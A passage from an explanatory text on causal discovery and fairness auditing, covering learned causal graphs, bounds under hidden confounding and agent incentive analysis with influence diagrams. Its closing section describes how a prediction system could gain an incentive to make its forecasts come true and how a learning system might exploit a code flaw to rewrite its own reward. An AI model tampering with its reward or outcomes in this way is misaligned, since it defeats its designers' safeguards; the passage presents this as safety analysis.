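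Another common algorithm, greedy equivalence search (GES), adds edges as long as they improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, then removes edges by the same standard. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) ran both algorithms on 100,000 simulated records with six variables. Both found all seven edges but could determine the direction of only four, and no amount of further data would have revealed the direction of the other three. A third algorithm, LiNGAM, can direct every edge if the relationships are linear and the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped). It recovered the true graph with uniform noise but got it wrong with Gaussian noise.

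Even a partly directed graph is reliable only under assumptions that the data cannot fully check. PC and GES need three:

- **No hidden confounders.** If two variables share an unmeasured cause, they stay dependent whatever else the analyst holds fixed, and the algorithm connects them as if one caused the other.
- **Faithfulness.** Every independence in the data must come from the structure of the graph. If nationality raised income by one route and lowered it equally by another, the two would look independent, and the algorithm could miss a real effect.
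- **No selection bias.** If two traits both make arrest more likely, they can be correlated among arrested people even though neither affects the other.

An extension of PC called FCI allows for hidden confounders, but its results are more ambiguous. According to the appendix to *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, some edges in its graphs may mean that X causes Y, that Y causes X, that something hidden causes both, or a mixture of these.

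Fairness researchers used learned graphs before they studied this ambiguity. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) applied PC to Adult, a standard set of US census records, and analyzed a single graph. In that graph, the effect of sex on having a high income was 0.025 through the direct path and 0.175 through paths that included marital status. With a threshold of 0.05, the paper found indirect discrimination against women but no direct discrimination. When *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applied GES to Adult, two edges remained undirected, so up to four graphs fitted the data.

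### How far the measures move

To see what one undirected edge can do, suppose that 80% of a country's citizens and 20% of its non-citizens hold a language certificate. A bank approves loans for 70% of people with the certificate and 20% of people without it, whatever their citizenship. It therefore approves 60% of citizens and 30% of non-citizens. If citizenship helps people to get the certificate, perhaps through free courses, the effect of citizenship on approval is the whole difference:

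P(approved | citizen) − P(approved | non-citizen) = 0.30

If instead the certificate is a condition for citizenship, it is a common cause of citizenship and approval. The analyst must then compare people with the same certificate status c and average over the population:

Σ_c [P(approved | citizen, c) − P(approved | non-citizen, c)] × P(c) = 0

The two graphs imply the same independences, so PC and GES would leave the edge between citizenship and certificate undirected.

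Binkytė and colleagues looked for such changes in real data. From the COMPAS records, they used race, sex, age, prior offences and violent reoffending within two years. The only background knowledge they gave the algorithms was that race, sex and age come before prior offences, which come before reoffending. When an edge remained undirected, they tried each permissible direction. The estimated total effect of race ranged from 0.050, under FCI with age and sex as common causes, to 0.125, under PC or GES with no common causes.

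They also measured indirect discrimination, meaning the effect of race through age or sex. They excluded the effect through prior offences, which they treated as a legitimate explanation. With PC's graph, indirect discrimination was 0.096 against non-white defendants if race caused age. Reversing only that arrow changed it to 0.064 in their favour.

However, the arrow that produced this reversal connects race and age, and neither can cause the other. The two are probably correlated in these records because of selection bias in who gets arrested and charged. The widest range in the Adult results also comes from an impossible arrow, this time between sex and age. Under PC and FCI, indirect discrimination against women was 0.184 if sex caused age and −0.003 if age caused sex. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) ruled out such arrows when it used FCI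 on COMPAS, and a few more restrictions left a single graph for each protected attribute.

The disagreement about direct discrimination is harder to dismiss. PC and FCI produced graphs with an arrow from race to reoffending, but GES and a fourth algorithm, designed for fairness work, did not. Since Binkytė and colleagues count any direct effect as unfair, whether they find direct discrimination depends on the algorithm they use.

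Fairness is harder to judge with a learned graph when the dataset is small. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared the graphs that four algorithms learned from the records of 299 heart-failure patients with a graph drawn up by a medical expert. The algorithms recovered between 6 and 10 of the expert's 27 connections. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with the graph from FCI, one of the four algorithms. The indirect effect also changed sign. But the standard deviations with the expert's graph exceeded 39 percentage points, which is too large for either change of sign to be meaningful. The expert's graph is also an uncertain standard, because it rests on one person's judgement and the medical literature, and contains loops that these algorithms cannot represent.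 Still, the low recovery rate suggests that a few hundred records are too few to learn a graph of this size.

### Features that are safe in every graph

A designer may not need to direct every edge. A predictor that uses none of the protected attribute's descendants is counterfactually fair, so it is enough to know which variables those are. Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort the variables into three groups:

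- A definite descendant descends from the protected attribute in every graph of the equivalence class.
- A definite non-descendant does so in none of them.
- A possible descendant does so in some but not in others.

Listing every graph would quickly become impractical, so researchers have derived a test that works on the partly directed graph. Suppose that plain lines connect nationality to a language certificate and to schooling, that arrows run from both of these to income, and that the certificate and schooling are not connected to each other. The two lines cannot both be arrows into nationality, because a graph where two unconnected causes meet there would belong to a different class. Nationality must therefore cause at least one of the certificate and schooling, and through it income. This makes income a definite descendant of nationality, even though the certificate and schooling are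 each only possible descendants.

The general procedure has three steps:

1. Find all paths from the protected attribute to the variable in question that have no shortcuts and never run against an arrow.
2. Collect the neighbours of the attribute at which these paths begin. If there are none, the variable is a definite non-descendant.
3. If the attribute has an arrow to one of these neighbours, or if two of them are not connected to each other, the variable is a definite descendant. Otherwise it is a possible descendant.

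Background knowledge of single arrows can move variables out of the third group, and assuming that nothing else in the graph causes the protected attribute empties the group. All the attribute's edges then point outwards. Zuo and colleagues prove that every other variable is then either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant, so the designer can choose fair features as well as if the whole graph were known. The assumption is easy to accept for sex but less safe for nationality, which may depend on a language certificate. If the designer in the example made this assumption, they would lose all three features.

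When possible descendants remain, the designer can leave them out, which guarantees fairness, or use them and risk some unfairness. Zuo and colleagues compared these choices on simulated data, using 100 random graphs for each size. They measured unfairness as the average change in a person's prediction when the protected attribute changed. At first they gave the method the correct equivalence class, but in an appendix to *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* they used GES to learn the class from the data. These are the averages for graphs with ten variables:

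| Inputs to the predictor | Unfairness, correct class | Error, correct class | Unfairness, learned class | Error, learned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.264 | 0.616 |
| Everything except the protected attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.203 | 0.631 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.084 | 1.071 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 0.000 | 1.137 | 0.079 | 1.112 |
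| All true non-descendants | 0.000 | 1.065 | 0.000 | 1.079 |

With the correct class, most of the loss of accuracy comes from fairness itself. Giving up the true descendants raises the error from 0.621 to 1.065, and not knowing the exact graph adds only another 0.072. (The results varied a great deal between graphs. In about one in ten, almost every variable descended from the protected attribute, so there was little left to predict from.)

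The fairness guarantee fails in the more realistic test, where the class of graphs is learned from data. A predictor that used only definite non-descendants of the protected attribute should have been perfectly fair, but its unfairness was 0.079, almost the same as when it also used possible descendants. It was still much fairer than a predictor that only left out the protected attribute. The proof holds for any graph in the class, but GES sometimes returned a class that did not contain the true graph.

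Nobody can measure this kind of failure directly in real data. Zuo and colleagues also predicted the mathematics grades of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute. The learned graph had only four descendants of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Removing them raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51 and reduced unfairness from 0.76 to zero. But Zuo and colleagues calculated the counterfactuals from a graph in the learned class, so the measured unfairness would have been zero whether or not the class was right.

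### Using the descendants as well

Leaving out every descendant is sometimes impossible. In a set of 32,581 loan records, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, found that every feature descended from the borrower's age, so a predictor restricted to non-descendants would have had no inputs. They therefore aimed for a weaker property, interventional fairness, which requires that

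P(Ŷ = y | A := a, X_ad := x) = P(Ŷ = y | A := a′, X_ad := x)

Here X_ad is the set of attributes through which an influence counts as legitimate. A construction company might include physical strength, even though gender affects it. The condition compares whole populations after an intervention, so it does not need individual counterfactuals, which cannot be determined from a partly directed graph. However, the comparison can miss harm to some people when favourable treatment of others offsets it.

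The predictor may use every variable, and training adds a penalty for any difference between the two sides of the equation. In simulations, some settings of the penalty made it nearly as fair as a predictor that uses no descendants and nearly as accurate as an unconstrained one. The data determine the size of the difference only if no plain line connects the protected attribute or a legitimate attribute to any of the remaining variables. Otherwise, the method averages the unfairness over the permissible directions of the line. In the bank example, that would give 0.15, halfway between an effect of 0.30 and none. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* instead penalizes the worst case, which would be 0.30 here. Its method also needs less of the graph, because it works with edges between clusters of variables and the structure inside each cluster can remain unknown.

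In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (2026), Su, Tan and colleagues return to individual counterfactuals and calculate a range of answers where the partly directed graph does not give a single one. Their method first finds the protected attribute's possible descendants, using only the edges around that attribute. A variable is independent of its non-descendants once its direct causes are held fixed. So, roughly, if another variable still depends on the protected attribute whichever possible set of direct causes is held fixed, it must be a descendant.

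The method then considers each possible set of descendants and takes the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities. If k of the facts used to describe a person are possible descendants, there are 2^k sets, usually far fewer than the number of graphs. Finally, the method changes some of an existing classifier's decisions, at random if necessary, to make as few errors as possible while keeping both the highest and lowest probabilities within 0.05 of the actual probability.

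In a simulation with 20 variables, Su and colleagues compared the ranges with the true counterfactual effects for four types of person:

| True effect | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.446 |
| −0.055 | −0.098 | 0.188 |
| 0.211 | −0.023 | 0.232 |
| 0.146 | −0.102 | 0.197 |

All four ranges contain the true value, but three also contain zero, so for those three people an auditor could not tell whether the attribute helped, harmed or made no difference.

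The corrected classifier did well in the comparisons. On COMPAS, it had an unfairness of 0.048 and an accuracy of 0.652, compared with 0.232 and 0.683 for an unconstrained classifier. A classifier restricted to definite non-descendants did worse than the corrected one on both measures, with an unfairness of 0.188 and an accuracy of 0.631. Its unfairness is odd, because such a classifier should be exactly fair in every graph of its class. It must have used a different class from the one that supplied the "true" graph, which Su and colleagues drew at random from a class learned with PC. The figures therefore show how well each method does if the learned class is right. The ranges also cover only different sets of descendants, and leave out the rival equations that gave Bob different counterfactual incomes under the same graph.

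Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, also depend less on the graph, because they ask only whether the protected attribute is a direct cause of the outcome. Their algorithm looks for the outcome's other direct causes and then tests whether the attribute and the outcome are still dependent once those are held fixed. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of variables, and on real data the algorithms they compared it with took between 46 and 5,870 times as long. The method allows hidden variables as long as none is a direct cause of the outcome, which is still a demanding condition for court records. It does not test for indirect discrimination.

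### An audit over many graphs

Valério and colleagues deal with auditing a classifier that already exists. Instead of one learned graph they use a large collection of them, which they call a bag, and report how much the verdict varies across it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a new sample from the training data, with replacement and of the same size. Repeat this, usually 100 times. This is called bootstrapping.
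2. Run a discovery algorithm on each sample, subject to any restrictions that the auditor imposes, such as "nothing causes race".
3. List every graph in each resulting equivalence class and put them all in the bag.
4. Fit linear equations to each graph, and use them to calculate a counterfactual version of each person in the test data.
5. Run the classifier on the counterfactual people and count how many decisions change.

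The positive switch rate is the proportion of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one if their protected attribute had been different. The negative switch rate is the reverse. The auditor calculates both rates for each graph, then reports each rate's mean and 95% interval across the bag of graphs.

The audit also measures how much the graphs disagree. If a proportion p of them contain a particular arrow, the entropy of that arrow is

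H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The total is the average score of all arrows that appear in at least one graph, on a scale from 0 to 1. An arrow found in half the graphs scores 1, and one found in 9% of them scores 0.44. Valério and colleagues calculate a separate figure for the part of the graph containing only the protected attribute and its descendants.

They first tested the method on 1,000 simulated records with a protected attribute A and two other features, X1 and X2. These are the results for a gradient-boosted classifier (a model built from many small decision trees):

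| Restriction | Mean positive switch rate | 95% interval | Entropy around A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 | 0.606 |
| A comes before X1 and X2 | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 | 0.367 |
| No arrow from A to X1 | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 | 0.256 |

The first row's mean switch rate of 0.210 could come from a mix of graphs with high rates and graphs with rates near zero, so it should not be read as moderate unfairness. The bag held 327 graphs, and the published counts and entropies match a simple breakdown. In 91 of the 100 samples, the algorithm returned A — X1 — X2, a class of three graphs, and in the other nine it connected all three variables, which gives a class of six. On that breakdown, 118 of the 327 graphs (36%) have an arrow from A to X1. If the switch rate were near 0.6 in those graphs and near zero in the rest, the mean would be about 0.210, even if few or no graphs had a rate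 close to that. The 36% does not estimate the probability of discrimination, because it comes from counting the members of each class, all of which fit the data equally well.

In the second and third rows the auditor has added one piece of knowledge, and both intervals are narrow. But they do not overlap, so at least one of them must exclude the true rate. The auditor could not detect this from the entropy around A, which is lowest in the row that shows almost no unfairness. But total entropy is higher in the third row than in the second (0.535 against 0.367), which might make an auditor suspicious of the restriction. A narrow interval means that the graphs allowed by the auditor's assumptions give similar rates, but those assumptions may still be wrong.

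On COMPAS, Valério and colleagues compared an unrestricted audit with one in which race, age and sex came first in the causal order and had no arrows between them. The restrictions reduced total entropy from 0.588 to 0.262 but raised the entropy around race from 0.259 to 0.329. Uncertainty about the graph therefore fell overall but rose in the part that matters for the audit, which the total alone would not show.

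The remaining disagreements among the graphs made no visible difference to the gradient-boosted classifier's decisions. Of the white defendants it predicted would not reoffend, 28.8% would have been predicted to reoffend had they been African-American, and the interval around that figure had zero width to three decimal places. On the Adult dataset, with only ten samples, the unrestricted audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. After the auditors imposed a causal order, the audit indicated unfairness against women with high confidence. In both cases, the confidence depends on the imposed order as well as on the data.

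The intervals cover variation between samples and the choice among graphs in a class, but not errors that all the graphs in the bag share. The same algorithm produces every graph, and it assumes faithfulness, no hidden confounders and no selection bias. If one of these assumptions fails, all the graphs can be wrong in the same way, and the interval may be just as narrow. Each graph also has linear equations in which a person's noise carries over unchanged to the counterfactual world, so none of them resembles the model in which Bob's noise changes sign.

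The COMPAS restrictions give a reason to doubt these shared assumptions. If race, age and sex have no causes in the graph and no arrows between them, the graph implies that they are independent. Yet in much the same records, PC connected race to age and sex. Forbidding those edges removes absurd arrows, such as one from age to race, but leaves the correlation unexplained. A hidden common cause or the selection of defendants could explain it, but the audit doesn't allow for either.

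## How far can hidden causes change a fairness verdict?

A hidden common cause was enough to reverse the verdict on Bob. Yet the bootstrap audit by Valério and colleagues, like most methods that learn a graph from data, assumes no hidden common causes. Two techniques drop this assumption. Partial identification calculates the full range of answers compatible with the data. Sensitivity analysis assumes a maximum strength for hidden causes and calculates how strong they would have to be to change the verdict.

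Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe both with one formula. Let Q(C) be the quantity of interest in a causal model C, such as the proportion of people whose prediction would change if their protected attribute did. Let M be the set of models that fit both the data and the analyst's assumptions. If M contains the true model, then

min Q(C) ≤ true value ≤ max Q(C), taken over all C in M

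Partial identification gives the two ends of this range. Sensitivity analysis uses a number δ to limit how badly an assumption may fail, and recalculates the range for increasing values of δ until it includes the opposite verdict.

### A bound without assumptions

Take again the bank that approves 60% of citizens and 30% of non-citizens, but suppose that its records leave out the language certificate and that 80% of applicants are citizens. The effect of citizenship is the approval rate if everyone were a citizen, minus the rate if nobody were. The first of these is

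P(citizen and approved) + P(non-citizen) × q₁

where q₁ is the proportion of non-citizens whom the bank would have approved had they been citizens. Nobody has observed q₁, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The first term is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the rate lies between 0.48 and 0.68. If nobody were a citizen, the rate would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 plus 0.8 × q₀, where q₀ is the proportion of citizens whom the bank would have approved as non-citizens. That gives a rate between 0.06 and 0.86. The effect is therefore at least 0.48 − 0.86 = −0.38 and at most 0.68 − 0.06 = 0.62.

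For any yes-or-no attribute A and decision Y, the same steps give

−P(A=1, Y=0) − P(A=0, Y=1) ≤ effect ≤ P(A=1, Y=1) + P(A=0, Y=0)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the range is always exactly 1 wide. It also always includes zero. Without data, the effect could be anything from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. But an auditor can never establish discrimination or rule it out from records of who got what without assuming something more.

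Sensitivity analysis makes such an assumption and varies it. Suppose that hidden causes alone could make the two groups' approval rates differ by at most δ. Then q₁ is within δ of 0.6, the rate for actual citizens, and q₀ is within δ of 0.3. For δ up to 0.3, the range becomes

0.30 − δ ≤ effect ≤ 0.30 + δ

The finding that citizenship matters therefore holds until δ reaches 0.30. The missing certificate has exactly that strength if people need it to become citizens, because it then accounts for the whole gap. An expert can now ask the more definite question of whether any unrecorded factor could plausibly make that much difference. The statistician Jerome Cornfield used the same reasoning in the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

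### Bounds for one person when the graph is known

A bound for an individual needs more of the graph. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, hold the graph fixed, assume that there are no hidden common causes, and let the equations vary. They prove that a person's counterfactual prediction is undetermined exactly when the facts used to describe the person include a variable that lies between the protected attribute and the prediction. If the description covers all the features, their bound for someone with attribute s′ is

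min_m P(ŷ | s, a, m) ≤ P(ŷ(S := s) | s′, a, m′) ≤ max_m P(ŷ | s, a, m)

Here a stands for the features that do not descend from the attribute, and m′ for the person's actual values of the features that do. The counterfactual person has the same a but could have any m, so the bound covers every possible m.

Suppose the bank does record the certificate, and citizenship helps people get one. A non-citizen without a certificate has a 20% chance of approval. As a citizen, this person would have a 20% chance without a certificate and a 70% chance with one, so the change is between 0 and 50 percentage points.

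Accounting for how common certificates are narrows that range. If everyone were a citizen, 80% of people would hold one, and if no one were, 20% would. So at least 60% of people would hold one only as citizens. They all belong to the 80% who would lack one as non-citizens, so at least three in four of that group would gain a certificate by being citizens. The change is therefore at least 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375.

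Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. If an attribute and a decision each have two values, there are only four types of person: those whom the bank would always approve, those it would never approve, those it would approve only as citizens and those it would approve only as non-citizens. Any equation and any hidden cause, however complicated, come down to a mix of these types. The same holds for larger graphs, with a set of types for each variable. If r is a combination of types, the method finds the smallest and largest values of

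P(ŷ(S := s₁ along π) | o) − P(ŷ(S := s₀) | o)

over all probabilities P(r) that are non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce the observed data. The facts about the person are o, and π is the set of paths that count as unfair. Both the objective and the constraints are linear in P(r), so standard software can find the exact ends of the range. The cost is the number of types, which is 2^(2^k) for a yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes. Three causes give 256 types, and five give more than four billion.

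The method needs the graph, but it lets the analyst choose where hidden causes may act. For the non-citizen without a certificate, the choice makes a large difference:

| Assumption | Change in the chance of approval as a citizen |
|---|---|
| Hidden causes may affect everything | −0.20 to 0.80 |
| Hidden causes may link citizenship and certificate, but do not affect the decision | 0 to 0.50 |
| No hidden common causes | 0.375 to 0.50 |
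| No hidden common causes, and citizenship never costs anyone a certificate | exactly 0.375 |

The second row matches the simple bound of Wu, Zhang and Wu, which does not use the link between citizenship and certificates. Their bound therefore still holds under some hidden confounding that they assumed was absent. This is useful to an auditor who has the bank's actual scoring rule and knows that it uses only the recorded features.

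The experiments in *PC-Fairness* show the same contrast. In simulated data without hidden common causes, the earlier method gave one group a range of −0.438 to −0.021, and the new method gave −0.078 to −0.021. With a tolerance of 0.1, only the new range shows that the decisions are fair to this group. In data with a hidden common cause, the ranges for all four groups were exactly 1 wide. One ran from −0.455 to 0.545, and the true effect was 0.151. Such a range runs from −p to 1 − p, where p is the group's actual chance of a positive decision, so the data did not limit the group's counterfactual chance at all.

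Bounds can still help to build a predictor. Wu, Zhang and Wu corrected a classifier's decisions, much as Su and colleagues later did, so that both bounds on the attribute's effect stayed within 0.05 of zero. They tested this on simulated records with no hidden common causes. In the corrected logistic regression, the attribute's true effect was at most 0.049 in every group. Accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 56.6% for a predictor that used only non-descendants of the attribute. They also tried a method from Kusner and colleagues that assumes additive noise in each feature. In one of the four groups, the resulting predictor reversed its decision for every person when the attribute changed. The true equations were not additive, so the method, which gives a single counterfactual instead of a range, gave the wrong one.

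### Hidden causes shared by the features

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, accept additive noise and a fixed graph, and vary only the correlation between the noise terms. In their law school example, race affects both earlier grades and entrance scores, and grades affect scores. A hidden cause such as family support might raise both, which would make their noise terms correlated. The test has three steps:

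1. Fit the model without any correlation, work out each student's noise terms, and train a predictor f on them. This predictor is fair if the model is right.
2. Refit the model with a correlation p between the noise terms, and use it to generate each student's counterfactual grades and scores.
3. Work out the counterfactual student's noise terms with the original model, and compare the two predictions.

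The unfairness is the average squared difference,

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(εᵢ) − f(ε′ᵢ))²

where εᵢ are student i's noise terms and ε′ᵢ those of the counterfactual student. With two noise terms, the researchers can simply try different values of p. With more, they set a limit p_max and use gradient ascent to search for the correlations within it that cause the most unfairness. Setting every correlation to the limit would not always work, because some combinations are impossible. If one noise term is equally correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, that correlation cannot exceed about 0.71.

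Kilbertus and colleagues ran the two-variable test on the law school records, and the search on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. The survey task was to predict health from satisfaction with the job, managers and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. In both cases, unfairness jumped at small correlations, levelled off, and rose again near the end of the range. For the law school, unfairness increased only gradually between correlations of about 0.1 and 0.9, and negative correlations raised it less. The researchers published these results as curves, without figures for the size of the change. They suspected that a slightly wrong model caused the first jump and that numerical instability caused the last rise.

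The plateau is less reassuring than it looks, because in a purely linear version of the law school model this kind of confounding cannot change the counterfactual prediction. Suppose race lowers grades by 2 points and entrance scores by 5 in total. Without correlated noise, the fitted model might attribute 3 of those 5 points to the lower grades and 2 to a direct effect. With correlated noise, it might attribute 2 to the lower grades and 3 to a direct effect. Either way, the counterfactual student gains 2 points in grades and 5 in scores, so the prediction is the same. Any unfairness the test finds must therefore come from curved relationships or from the fitting procedure.

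Kilbertus and colleagues also report that two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without, were more unfair than the fair predictor at every level of confounding. But they measured the unfairness of those two by how far their predictions differed from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions would change for the same person. The comparison therefore does not show which predictor is more sensitive to hidden causes.

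### Hidden causes of the protected attribute

The family circumstance in Bob's case affects nationality, and the law school test leaves out hidden causes of this kind. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for them. It uses a fixed graph with a protected attribute, measured variables that cause the attribute or share causes with it, mediators that the attribute affects, and an outcome. The attribute may share hidden causes with any of the other variables, and the equations are not fixed.

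Their measure of strength is a number Γ of at least 1. If u is a value of the hidden cause, z the measured background and p = P(a | z), they require that

1 / ((1 − Γ)p + Γ) ≤ P(u | z, a) / P(u | z, A := a) ≤ 1 / ((1 − Γ⁻¹)p + Γ⁻¹)

In other words, learning the hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds that a person belongs to group a by at most Γ. At Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. At Γ = 2, if half of people belong to the group, a hidden trait can be at most a third more or less common in the group than overall. The family circumstance completely determined Bob's nationality, so no finite Γ would be large enough to allow for it.

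From Γ, Schröder and colleagues derive the tightest possible ranges for three effects. The direct effect bypasses the mediators and the indirect effect runs through them. The spurious effect is the part of the gap between groups that comes from shared causes and not from the attribute itself. They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst case of each effect below a limit. In one simulation with hidden confounding, the results were:

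| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there are no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

For both effects, most of the improvement came from imposing any fairness constraint. Worst-case training lowered the upper end of the direct effect further, from 0.06 to 0.01, but this drop of 0.05 is no larger than the standard deviation of the upper end over five runs with the ordinary constraint. On records of American prisoners convicted of drug offences, the unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case network predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these records, so the result cannot confirm that the ranges were right. They are right only if Γ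 is large enough, and observational data cannot show whether it is.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) sets no limit on the strength of hidden causes and instead weights each possible model by how well it fits the data. It keeps the graph it learned from the COMPAS records fixed and lets the equations and the distribution of hidden causes vary. With four yes-or-no variables, a hidden cause with 17 possible values can represent any other, however complicated, so the paper can draw 4,000 models according to their weights and report the middle 95% of their results.

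For race, the spurious effect on the chance of a high risk score was between 0.235 and 0.277. The direct and indirect effects were exactly zero because the graph had no path from race to the score. The score is therefore fair with respect to race by Kusner and colleagues' definition, even though African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely to get a high one. Without such a path, the spurious effect equals the observed gap, so the narrow interval reflects only sampling error and is little evidence about hidden causes. The main uncertainty is whether the path exists, and the method fixed that before drawing any models. The paper argues that the spurious effect should count as unfair anyway, since it might run through something like a defendant's postcode.

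Where the graph did contain paths, the intervals were much wider. For defendants over 30, being under 30 would have directly raised the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 percentage points. The spurious effect of age was between −0.26 and 0.32, so it could be positive or negative. These intervals may also be too narrow. If two models fit the data equally well, the number of draws from each depends on their initial weights, so a 95% interval can exclude answers that the data allow. The paper suggests using the smallest and largest draws to approximate the worst case.

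### Are wide bounds any use?

One objection is that an auditor cannot act on a range from −0.45 to 0.55. Fawkes and colleagues found that ranges this wide are common, although they mostly studied faulty data and group error rates rather than hidden causes and counterfactuals. They used one small, fixed graph for each kind of fault, treated all the features as unobserved and varied how much of the data was faulty. On the Adult records, they trained a classifier to have similar error rates for both groups. When up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing, the gap in error rates could be as large as the measure permits. Across 14 datasets, small faults made most fairness measures uninformative, though a comparison of how often each group gets a positive prediction was less affected.

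The usual reply is that a narrower answer would rest on unchecked assumptions, and another experiment by Fawkes and colleagues supports this. The COMPAS data record only the reoffending that the authorities detected. If every recorded offence is real but some offences go unrecorded, there is a wide range of possible values for the false negative rate, the share of actual reoffenders whom the tool predicted would not reoffend. The range shrinks to a single number, however many offences went unrecorded, if the auditor also assumes that detection within each racial group is unrelated to the features behind the prediction. The detected reoffenders are then a random sample of all reoffenders in their group. This assumption is doubtful, because police may patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and a defendant's neighbourhood may also be related to the prediction. Fawkes and colleagues warn that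 unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with few assumptions and see which ones affect the result most.

The objection is right about bounds that assume nothing, because no one can decide a case from a range that always includes zero. The remedy is to add assumptions one at a time and report what each contributes, as in the table for the non-citizen without a certificate, rather than start from the last row. Sensitivity analysis is often the more useful of the two techniques, because it gives people a specific strength of confounding to argue about and compare with the strength of causes they have measured.

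A wide range can also help an auditor decide what to measure next. If the bank started recording certificates, and there were no other hidden common causes, the range for the average effect of citizenship would narrow from between −0.38 and 0.62 to two possible values, 0.30 and 0. The correct value depends on the direction of the arrow between citizenship and certificate, which the auditor could find out by reading the citizenship rules.

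## Why did incentive research at first take the graph as given?

Incentive researchers study systems that people designed, so they hoped to settle most of the arrows in their graphs by having the designers read their own code. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) lists the need to know the diagram as a limitation. But it adds that people often know the rough structure of an interaction, or can guess it with some confidence, even when they don't know the exact relationships. When the structure is more uncertain, the paper suggests, the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible structures.

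*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) cites an argument that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues, 2021) concedes that the analyst must know the causal relationships between the variables, but argues that these relationships often follow directly from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

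Incentive researchers knew they were assuming the graph was correct, and the assumption came naturally with influence diagrams. These diagrams come from decision analysis, where people draw them to work through their own choices, so a diagram only has to capture the decision-maker's view of the problem. But incentive researchers use them to predict what a trained system will do, so the arrows have to match the system's real environment.

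### No numbers, but every arrow

Path tests made the assumption easier to accept because they need little besides the graph. *Agent Incentives* tests for an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by checking for a directed path from the decision through X to utility. If there is no such path, the proof rules out the incentive whatever the equations are, because either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. In both cases, giving X the value it would have had under another decision leaves utility unchanged.

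If there is a path from the decision through X to utility, we can choose equations in which each variable after the decision copies the one before it on the path, and all variables off the path are 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, utility would be 0. At least one set of equations therefore produces the incentive.

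A claim that a system is safe relies on the first half of this proof, which covers only equations in which each variable depends only on the variables with arrows into it. A missing arrow therefore means that the direct effect is exactly zero, while an arrow allows any effect, including zero.

A cautious modeller can therefore draw every doubtful arrow. Extra arrows can add a path from the decision through X to utility, but they can never remove one. The price is false alarms: if the modeller draws every arrow that the order of events permits, the test flags every variable between the decision and the reward. (Response incentives work differently. An extra arrow into the decision can make another observation useless, and so remove an incentive.)

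Repeating the analysis for several diagrams gives a finer answer than combining them into one. Suppose one expert thinks that posts change opinions but opinions do not affect clicks, and another thinks that opinions affect clicks but posts do not change opinions. Neither expert's diagram has a path from posts to clicks through opinions, but a diagram with both arrows does. Ten doubtful arrows give up to 1,024 diagrams, which a computer can check almost at once, though it can only check structures that somebody has thought of.

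### What designers know about their own systems

The reply about design choices works well for rewards and observations. One example in the 2019 paper is a question-answering system that earns a reward when its answer turns out correct. If the system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. The diagram has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system may have an incentive to influence the world.

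A proposal called the counterfactual oracle breaks this path with a coin toss. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always 0, which removes the arrows into the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world, and a machine later compares the answer with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1.

The designers can be almost certain of the first change, because they write the line of code that sets the reward to 0. The second change also depends on people, since an employee or an intruder might read the answer. Even code can have effects its programmers did not intend. Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in the video game *Super Mario World* can make the game run arbitrary code. A learning system might in principle use a flaw like this to rewrite its own reward function, and the designers would not have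 drawn an arrow for that effect in their graph.

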